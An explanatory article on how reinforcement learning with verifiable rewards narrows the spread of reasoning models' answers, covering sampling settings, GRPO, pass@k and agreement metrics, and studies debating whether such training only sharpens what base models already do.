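# How reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards narrows the spread of reasoning models' answers

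## How repeated answers are sampled, scored and compared

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right ones more likely. Developers use RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out their working at length before giving a final answer.

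By 2024, researchers had noticed a side effect of this training. A trained model solves more problems on a single try than its base model (the same model before this training), but when both get hundreds of tries at each problem, the base model often solves as many or more. The trained model's attempts also look more alike. This may be because it finds the correct answer more reliably, or because its sampling has collapsed onto a few methods, which would produce agreement whether or not the answer was correct. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters working on mathematics and code, so the findings may not hold for the largest current models.

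### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. A decoder then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The decoder can use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or sampling, which draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities.

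Two settings control how widely the draws range. Temperature, T, divides every score z before the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support system has four candidate next tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives their probabilities at three temperatures and, in the last column, the token entropy, −Σ p ln p. Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. It is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1.39 if four tokens share it equally.

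| T | look up the order | escalate | ask for details | deny the request | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

The other setting is top-p, or nucleus sampling. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it because a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together are sampled often enough to make a text incoherent. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, the decoder in the toy case would keep three tokens and could never deny the request. At T = 0.5 it would keep only two.

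Reasoning models commonly run at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95. *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) used those values for the open reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, following a recommendation meant to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. The paper also tested OpenAI's o3-mini but could not control either setting, which is one reason careful comparisons of spread tend to use open models.

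A run is one independently sampled response, including its reasoning and final answer. Runs diverge because each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the probabilities for the next token. Even if the most likely token had a 99% probability at every step, only about one in 23,000 runs would choose it every time in a 1,000-token response. Many of the differences are harmless rewordings, but some lead to another method or to a mistake.

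Some variation remains even under greedy decoding, because computers round their sums and the total can depend on the order of addition. That order depends on whether the system processes a request alone or in a batch with others (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). The effect is large for reasoning models. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model greedily under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit one. In one example, the model gave "have" and "know" probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64% as the next word, close enough for rounding to reverse their order, and the two responses differed from that word on. The spread measured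 across runs therefore mixes the model's own uncertainty with rounding noise, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same hardware and precision for both.

### One step of training

RLVR also starts by sampling answers at random. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) define the reward as the output of a deterministic verifier, which is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. The training objective is the expected reward over questions and sampled answers, which amounts to accuracy on a single try.

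A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The method it replaced needed a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate each run's expected score. GRPO drops the second model and compares each run's score with the average across attempts at the same question.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step sampled 16 runs (usually called rollouts) for each of 32 questions, or 512 runs in all, at temperature 1 and with an initial limit of 32,768 tokens per run. A program compared the final answer with the known one or, for code, ran the result against test cases. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags.

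The algorithm then turns rewards into advantages:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the reward of one run, and the mean and standard deviation come from the group of runs on that question. Suppose 4 of the 16 runs are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right run has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong run −0.58. If only one run is right, its advantage is +3.87 and every other run has −0.26. With rewards of 0 and 1 the result depends only on q, the fraction of the group that is right, a form that *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) uses: the advantage works out at √((1 − q)/q) for right runs and −√(q/(1 − q)) for wrong ones. A rare success gets a strong push and a routine one a weak push.

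If all 16 runs are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no signal. This happens often on hard questions. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time will get all 16 runs wrong in 61% of groups. For such groups the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations set a small minimum for the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) does. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants that treat these cases differently. DAPO filters out questions with no right runs, and Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation.

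The update then raises the probability of runs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version for rewards on the final result, every token in a run has the same advantage, so a false start that the run later corrected is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The verifier also gives every correct run the same score, so the reward does not favour keeping a second route to an answer.

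Two mechanisms limit how far the model moves during training. First, the algorithm compares a run's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that produced it. Once this ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. The ratio matters because DeepSeek sampled 8,192 runs at a time and divided them among 16 updates, so by the last update the model was no longer the one that had produced the runs. Second, the model is penalised for drifting away from a reference copy. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this penalty had a small weight, 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the penalty can't have kept the trained model very close to its base.

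Single-try accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over this training. Everyone in the debate accepts gains of this kind, but they disagree about what happens when a model gets more than one try.

### Scoring more than one run

Pass@1 is a model's accuracy on one try, averaged over many runs. A reliable estimate takes many runs per question. *Light-R1* (2025) reports that the same model's scores differed by over 3 points between evaluations that used 16 or fewer runs per question, and by about 1 point between evaluations that used 64.

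Pass@k generalises this to the chance that at least one of k runs is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each run, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The true p is unknown, though, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the estimator that is now standard. Draw n runs, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

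pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain no correct one. Averaging the result over all problems gives the score for a benchmark.

The correction matters most for problems that a model rarely solves, and those problems decide the comparison at large k. In one of Chen and colleagues' example programming problems, their model Codex had a success probability of 0.005, which gives a true pass@100 of 0.39. With 200 runs, the naive formula would average 0.33 and the unbiased one 0.39.

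The curves of two models can cross as k grows, as an example with two problems shows. Suppose the base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.30 and a hard one with probability 0.03, and that after training it solves the easy one with probability 0.90 and never solves the hard one.

| k | Base, easy problem | Base, hard problem | Base, average | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.030 | 0.165 | 0.450 |
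| 5 | 0.832 | 0.141 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.882 | 0.167 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.623 | 0.811 | 0.500 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.500 |

The trained model is nearly three times as accurate on one try, but the base model leads from k = 6 onwards. At small k, the score mostly reflects how reliably a model solves problems within its reach. At large k, it approaches a count of the problems the model can solve at all, so the difference between success rates of 0.03 and 0 on the hard problem affects the score more than the difference between 0.30 and 0.90 on the easy one. Yue and colleagues found similar crossings in real models, with the base model catching up at tens or hundreds of runs.

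The example assumes a success probability of exactly zero, which no experiment could establish, because a finite number of runs can't distinguish a solution the model has lost from one it produces very rarely. A model that fails 128 times out of 128 may still have a success probability of 0.001. Replacing the zero with that value would raise the trained model's average at k = 128 to 0.56.

Temperature complicates the comparison further. Chen and colleagues found that a 679-million-parameter version of Codex did best at temperature 0.2 for pass@1 and at 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of runs is more likely to contain a correct one. If training has concentrated a model's probabilities, comparing it with its base model at the same temperature may not be fair at large k.

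Lucky guesses can also raise pass@k. This is a minor worry for code, since a random program almost never passes a full set of tests. But an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one with a probability of 0.64. Models don't guess blindly, and Yue and colleagues read samples of the reasoning by hand to check for lucky hits. Still, a high pass@k in mathematics needs that kind of check before it counts as evidence of ability.

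Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct run among the k. A user with a mathematics question usually can't, and would have to take the most frequent answer instead. Maj@k is the chance that this answer is correct. Voting helps if the right answer is the most common one, even at well below half of all runs, and hurts if a particular wrong answer is more common. With only two possible answers, voting over five runs raises a success probability of 0.7 to 0.84 but lowers one of 0.4 to 0.32. A correct answer that appears in 3% of runs is enough for a pass@128 of about 0.98, but it would win a large vote only if every wrong answer were rarer still.

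*DeepSeekMath* reported an early case of reinforcement learning improving maj@k but not pass@k. DeepSeek's researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of mathematics problems before and after the training. They tentatively concluded that the training had promoted right answers the model could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. The reward came from a learned scoring model rather than a checking program, so the experiment wasn't RLVR in the strict sense.

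### Measuring agreement

Both pass@k and maj@k require an answer key. The agreement rate does not: it is the chance that two independent runs on one question give the same final answer, right or wrong. If the possible answers have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, two runs both give answer i with probability p_i², and so

agreement rate = Σ p_i²

From a finite set of runs one can estimate it as the share of pairs whose answers match.

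If a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, the agreement rate is 0.16 + 6 × 0.01 = 0.22. If, after training, the right answer has probability 0.7 and a single wrong answer has the other 0.3, the agreement rate rises to 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

Most of that rise follows arithmetically from the higher accuracy and shouldn't be read as growing conviction. If accuracy had risen to 0.7 with the remaining 0.3 still divided evenly among six wrong answers, agreement would already have reached 0.505. Only the last 0.075 comes from the wrong runs all giving the same answer. If accuracy instead stays at 0.4 and all the wrong runs give the same answer, agreement is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, more than double the starting value. The model is no more accurate than before, and a majority vote over many runs would now nearly always return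 the wrong answer.

The general rule takes one line. Let a be the accuracy on a question with one right answer, and s the chance that two wrong runs agree with each other. Then

agreement rate = a² + s(1 − a)²

For a fixed s, the chance of agreement increases with a once a exceeds s/(1 + s). This threshold is 1/7 for six equally likely wrong answers and never more than 1/2. Above it, a more accurate model's answers must agree more often unless its mistakes also become more scattered. A rise in agreement during training is therefore, by itself, weak evidence for any theory of why it rose. Comparisons are more informative when they hold accuracy fixed or examine the wrong runs separately.

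Agreement between runs matters in practice because people use it to gauge a model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of three common kinds of confidence measure, along with token probabilities and the confidence that a model states in words. Any such measure needs to be calibrated, meaning that the model's confidence matches how often it is right. If 80% of runs agree on an answer, that answer should be correct about 80% of the time. A change in training that raised agreement without a matching rise in accuracy would break this calibration, and users without an answer key couldn't tell.

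### Spread in tokens, reasoning paths and answers

A model can become less diverse in its tokens, its reasoning paths or its final answers. Token entropy, as in the temperature table, measures uncertainty in the choice of the next token, and researchers usually average it over a whole response. When it falls very low during training, they call this entropy collapse. A reasoning path is the sequence of steps a run takes to reach its answer. Answer entropy applies the same formula, −Σ p ln p, to the final answers from many runs on one question. In the example above, it drops from 1.75 to 0.61 while agreement rises from 0.22 to 0.58.

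Token entropy can change separately from the variety of methods and answers. If a model begins its sentences with "so", "thus" or "hence" more or less at random, and training leaves only "so", token entropy falls but the methods and answers stay the same.

Answer agreement and token entropy can both miss the loss of a reasoning method. For example, half of a model's runs might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them off, 1 with 100 and 2 with 99, while the other half apply the formula n(n + 1)/2. All of them arrive at 5,050. If training removes the pairing method, the runs no longer differ in method, but their agreement stays perfect. Average token entropy hardly changes either. An even choice between two methods, made at a single token, contributes 0.69 nats at that position, which adds only 0.0007 to the average over a 1,000-token response. Slightly more varied wording elsewhere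 would offset the loss.

Final answers can also change while the reasoning steps stay the same. For example, every run might follow the same steps, including multiplying 17 by 24, but some runs might write 418 instead of 408. Training that corrects this error makes the final answers converge but barely changes average token entropy.

A measurement at one level therefore can't replace measurements at the others. A fall in token entropy doesn't prove that a model has lost any methods, and runs that all answer 5,050 may have used one method or two. The number of methods affects how strongly twenty matching runs support an answer. Their agreement is some evidence that the answer is right if they used several methods with different opportunities for error, but if they all followed the same path, an error in a shared step would appear in all twenty.

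Researchers still dispute two questions about RLVR. The first is whether the training lets a model solve problems that were out of its base model's practical reach, or only moves probability onto outputs the base model already produced, which is called sharpening. The second is whether agreement across runs reflects a firm view or only collapsed sampling. If the model has a firm view, its answer should survive a different reasoning path, a reworded question and a challenge from the user, and the model should hold the answer less strongly when it is wrong. Collapsed sampling would produce just as much agreement, but gives no reason to expect these other properties.

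## The view that training only sharpens what the base model can already do

Many who hold the sharpening view claim both that RLVR does not enable a model to solve any problems the base model could not, and that it leaves the model unable to solve some problems the base model could. These claims need separate evidence, because the first could be true even if the second is false.

### Why training might not find new solutions

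RLVR can only reward runs that the model has produced, and at the start of training the model produces whatever its base would. Yue and colleagues argue that this starting point makes the training possible but also limits it. A model that picked at random from tens of thousands of tokens would never arrive at a correct proof, so it relies on patterns from pretraining, when it learned to predict text. A run that strays far from those patterns is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training pushes the model back towards them. By contrast, programs that learned Go or Atari games by reinforcement learning had far fewer moves to choose from, often started without pretraining, and kept finding new strategies.

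The number of runs drawn during training could tightly limit what it can reward. In one of Yue and colleagues' experiments, each training step drew 8 runs on each of 128 problems from a set of 2,000, or about 230 runs per problem over 450 steps. If the model solves a problem once in 10,000 runs, there is only a 2% chance that any of the 230 is correct. Training can therefore directly reward correct answers to roughly the problems that the base model would solve in a few hundred tries, which are also the problems that pass@256 counts as solved.

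The calculation assumes that the success rate on the hard problem does not change while the model trains on the others. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to one in 100, correct runs will start to appear, and training can reinforce them. The argument makes sharpening plausible, but only experiments can show whether skills transfer in this way.

### Base and trained models compared

Yue and colleagues ran the broadest early test. They took models that other groups had trained with GRPO or a variant of it, and compared each with the model it started from.

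| Field | Starting models | Trained versions | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | SimpleRL-Zoo | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math (7 billion), Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | Oat-Zero, DAPO | AIME 2024 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-Instruct (7 billion), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (14 billion) | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench; also HumanEval+ and MBPP+ for Code-R1 |

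They also trained a 7-billion-parameter vision model on geometry problems and tested it on math problems with pictures. Only the models in the mathematics rows were trained from true base models. The code and vision models had already had some fine-tuning, because RLVR tends to be unstable without it.

Yue and colleagues sampled both models in each pair at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per run in mathematics. They drew 128 runs per problem on most mathematics tests and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. They gave the base models no few-shot prompts (worked examples placed before the question) because the examples might have supplied some of the reasoning. Without such examples, a base model often rambles or puts its answer in the wrong place, which lowers its pass@1.

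*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a similar practice of dropping worked examples on hard problems because they can constrain how long a model reasons. It reports that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base could solve difficult tasks without examples, though not often. So newer base models also solve hard problems occasionally, as the small ones of 2024 did, although the finding comes without a comparison to trained versions.

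In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base models overtook the trained ones on every mathematics benchmark as k increased. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO started nearly 30 points above their base models but fell behind at larger k. The code and vision models showed the same pattern.

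The accuracies on individual problems help explain the crossing. On Minerva, training a 7-billion-parameter model increased the number of problems with an accuracy near 1 and reduced the number with low accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2, which raised the average. But it also increased the number with an accuracy of exactly 0.

Yue and colleagues then checked which problems each model had solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved. If training regularly enabled models to solve new problems, the two trained models should have solved more than one new problem between them, although these are small samples.

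### Training length, algorithm and settings

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves to see how the narrowing develops. They used 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems from Omni-MATH for training and held back another 821 for testing. The table gives the scores for GRPO in per cent.

| Training steps | Training set, pass@1 | Training set, pass@256 | Held-out set, pass@1 | Held-out set, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
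|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Yue and colleagues emphasise that pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell, but those figures cover only steps 150 to 450. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 on the held-out problems from 10.2 to 25.1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added only 3.2 points to held-out pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points, so most of the 16.4-point gain on the training problems didn't carry over to new ones. By step 450 the model had been through the training set about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from overtraining on a small set of problems, which a larger set might avoid.

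The choice of algorithm mattered less. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, ReMax, RLOO, Reinforce++ and DAPO, which differ mainly in how they estimate a run's advantage and which questions they keep. For each algorithm, they computed a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They report gaps between 42.6 and 43.9 points on the held-out problems, but the scores they print give a wider range, from 41.0 for RLOO to 45.3 for ReMax. Closing the gap is a demanding standard, because the trained model would have to solve on its first attempt every problem that the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

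Some of these scores are exceptions to the crossing. At k = 256 on the held-out problems, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored 69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%, slightly above the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at the same k, above the base model's 96.2%. The differences are too small to show that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, but the scores show that RLVR can more than double single-try accuracy without a measurable loss at this k.

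Drawing more rollouts during training should help if the model misses rare solutions for lack of samples. When Yue and colleagues raised the number per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the trained one. They stopped at 220 steps for lack of computing power, before the model had converged, so the comparison is imperfect. They also added a penalty for drifting from the base model, with a weight of 0.001. Pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, even though such a penalty should preserve the base model's variety.

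### Would the base model have written the same solutions?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so overlapping sets of solved problems don't show that the solutions themselves came from the base model. Yue and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean that it found the text less likely. They picked two AIME problems at random and had the base and trained 7-billion-parameter models each write 16 responses to each. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. The trained model was writing the sort of solution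 that its base already found most natural.

Two problems are very few for a claim about all reasoning paths. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) measured the likelihood of responses to all 500 problems in MATH500 under Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Responses from a GRPO-trained version of that model clustered at the highest likelihoods.

The other weakness, which a larger sample doesn't remove, is that perplexity averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20, replacing one ordinary token with one that the base model would choose once in a million times raises the perplexity only to about 1.22. If that token starts a different method, the base model would almost never write the solution, yet it would still count as typical under the test. Low perplexity is good evidence that the trained model writes like its base model, but weaker evidence that the base model would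 have found the decisive step.

### Counting the problems kept, lost and gained

A model that loses ten questions and gains ten others keeps the same average pass@k. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore tracked each question separately in *The Invisible Leash?*. They counted a question as kept if both the starting model and the trained model solved it at least once within a fixed number of runs, lost if only the starting model did, and gained if only the trained model did. They used up to 8,192 runs per question in mathematics and up to 2,048 in most other fields, which included science, factual questions, logic and code.

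| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics, 256 runs) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
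| Open Vision Reasoner 7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

In all eight comparisons, the questions a model could no longer solve after training outnumbered those it could newly solve. ProRL is the most informative case because NVIDIA designed it for long training and added measures to keep the model exploring. Version 2 could still solve 93% of the questions its starting model could solve, and only 2% of the questions it solved were ones the starting model could not.

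The evidence for shrinkage is much weaker in the larger models. A question that a model solves about once in 8,000 runs can be solved in one set of runs and not in the next, so even two identical models would show some gains and losses, in equal numbers on average. Chance can't plausibly explain 175 losses against 48 gains. But for the 39 questions that changed with Phi-4-reasoning-plus, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed 23 to 16 about a third of the time.

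Results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, vary widely by task. In a hard version of graph colouring, the solver must colour a network so that no two linked points match. ProRL's starting model solved 12% of these puzzles on one try and ProRL solved 96%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 tries, so training only sharpened what the starting model could already do. On a task that involves counting legs in lists of animals, the starting model rose from 4% on one try to 40% within 1,024 tries, while ProRL rose only from 28% to 30%. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL led at every number of tries and was still ahead by 49% to 35% at 16,384 tries.

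ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym tasks, and some of its advantage there came from having learned the required answer format. Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts and accepted more answer formats to make the comparison fairer. ProRL still led on boxnet after these changes, so that lead is harder to attribute to formatting.

They also measured each model's perplexity on solutions written by other, stronger models, where lower perplexity means the model gives the text a higher probability. On AIME 2024 questions that the starting model could solve but ProRL could not, ProRL's perplexity on solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.12, against 1.70 for the starting model. On OlympiadBench questions that only ProRL could solve, perplexity fell from 1.65 for the starting model to 1.38 for ProRL. ProRL therefore gave less probability to solutions for the questions it lost and more to solutions for those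 it gained. The gained questions don't fit the view that training only repeats the answers the base model was already most likely to give.

### Distillation as a contrast

Distillation trains a smaller model to reproduce solutions written by a stronger one. It can widen the smaller model's coverage, which shows that small models have room for more abilities. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model was well ahead at every k they tested. They conclude that distillation, unlike RLVR, brings in new reasoning patterns.

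For a closer comparison, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, one with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions, and the other with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model scored 40.8% with one try and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 tries, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, supervised fine-tuning never reduced total coverage, while DAPO reduced it on four and increased it on the two AIME sets.

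A written solution gives a model far more information than a mark of right or wrong, so it isn't surprising that a model can learn more from it. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained partly by RLVR from a much larger base model, and the patterns it passed on may have come from that base model or developed during its training. Most of the starting models in the counts above, including ProRL's, were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so some of what they could do before the training under study may have come from reinforcement learning on a larger model.

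### Tracing outputs back to pretraining

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what data the Qwen or Llama models were pretrained on, so it is hard to say what RLVR added. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on public data. The data included three sets of worked mathematics problems with recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked which format the models used.

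The models came to answer mostly in one format. In the main 150-million-parameter experiment, nearly all responses were in the TinyGSM style before the end of the first pass through the training questions, and accuracy rose most during the same period. By the end of training, maj@64 had improved by about 5% and pass@64 had fallen slightly.

Training usually settled on the most accurate format, but not always. One model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and moved to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Another model, pretrained with twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, started from a similar mix, and TinyGSM was again more accurate. But training settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and the final accuracy was lower. Training can therefore amplify a habit for reasons other than its success rate.

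Zhao and colleagues also found that raising the weight of the penalty on drift from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some responses in ordinary language. Pass@1 ended up about the same and pass@64 stayed stable. In a much larger model, Yue and colleagues' penalty lowered pass@128 at a weight of 0.001, so the effect on coverage probably depends on the penalty's strength and on the model.

*Echo Chamber* is direct evidence of sharpening, since the researchers could match the surviving outputs to their source. But a program and a paragraph can carry out the same steps, so settling on one format doesn't necessarily mean settling on one method. Some of the results also suggest that training did more than select a format. After training on GSM8K questions alone, one of the 1-billion-parameter models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH500. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the models improved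 little or not at all in pass@1 and maj@64, but their pass@64 went up. This reversal of the usual pattern suggests that practice on easy problems can sometimes help a model solve a few hard ones.

### Similar gains from sampling alone

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, sampling from the base model in a better way should give much the same result without any training. Karan and Du tried this by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales, making likely responses even more likely. They found that α = 4 worked best.

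Lowering the temperature resembles sampling from the power distribution, but it sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time instead of whole responses. In an example adapted from theirs, a response can start with A or B. Starting with A leads to one response with a probability of 0.4, and starting with B leads to three responses with a probability of 0.2 each. At a temperature of 0.5, which corresponds to α = 2, the response starts with A with a probability of 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%. Under the power distribution, that probability is 0.4² / (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²), or 57%. Low temperature makes the most likely response rarer than its original 40% because it favors B's higher total probability, even though that total is split among three less likely responses.

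Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their algorithm generates a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, and rewrites everything from that point on. It then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that favours the one more probable under the base model. After ten attempts, it moves on to the next block. The procedure needs no answer key, but it generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

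They compared it with the same models after GRPO training on competition mathematics from the MATH dataset. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in a single try on MATH500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
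| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

GRPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 28.9 points. Low temperature alone achieved two thirds of that gain, and power sampling achieved 87%. Power sampling did better than GRPO on programming, which the GRPO models had not trained on. The Phi results are weaker evidence about RLVR in general, because GRPO hardly helped that model in mathematics and made it worse at programming.

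The measured gain also depends on how researchers test the base model. Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.5% on MATH500 in Yue and colleagues' experiments and 49.8% in Karan and Du's, while the versions trained with GRPO scored almost the same, 74.4% and 74.0%. Training appears to have added about 40 points in the first paper and 24 in the second. The difference probably comes from the prompts and sampling settings.

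This is perhaps the best evidence that much of what RLVR adds on a single try was already in the base model. But matching a score doesn't prove that RLVR works by the same mechanism. The responses were also short, averaging under 700 tokens, and the gains were modest compared with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's improvement on AIME 2024. It is unknown whether sampling alone could reproduce a gain like that. *Reasoning with Sampling* has prompted follow-up work, including *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), which uses entropy to guide the sampling.

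### Sharpening need not lose anything

Karan and Du's results also complicate the second claim, that training reduces the range of problems a model can solve. On MATH500, power sampling outperformed both the base model and GRPO at a moderate number of tries (k), and it converged with the base model at large k. It improved single-try accuracy without the usual drop in performance at large k.

Wu and colleagues prove a related result for training. Suppose the base model's correct responses to a question have a total probability of c. The ideal update, which maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor:

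e^β / (1 − c + c·e^β)

where a larger β gives more weight to the reward. The factor is never below 1, so pass@k can't fall for any k. If one correct method has a probability of 0.02 and another 0.01, an update that multiplies them by 20 takes them to 0.40 and 0.20. The model becomes much more accurate and the second method is still half as common as the first.

Real training must depart from this ideal, since the trained model can no longer solve some problems that the base model could. Each update is estimated from only a few runs, and all problems share one set of parameters, so an update for one problem also changes the model's behaviour on others. The losses that Yue and Wu and their colleagues measured are therefore not an inevitable result of rewarding correct answers, and a better training method might avoid them.

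### What success at large k can show

If a model fails a problem n times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 2.3% for 128 runs, 0.29% for 1,024 and 0.037% for 8,192. The trained model might therefore solve some of the extra Minerva problems with an accuracy of 0 after training once in 50 or 100 runs.

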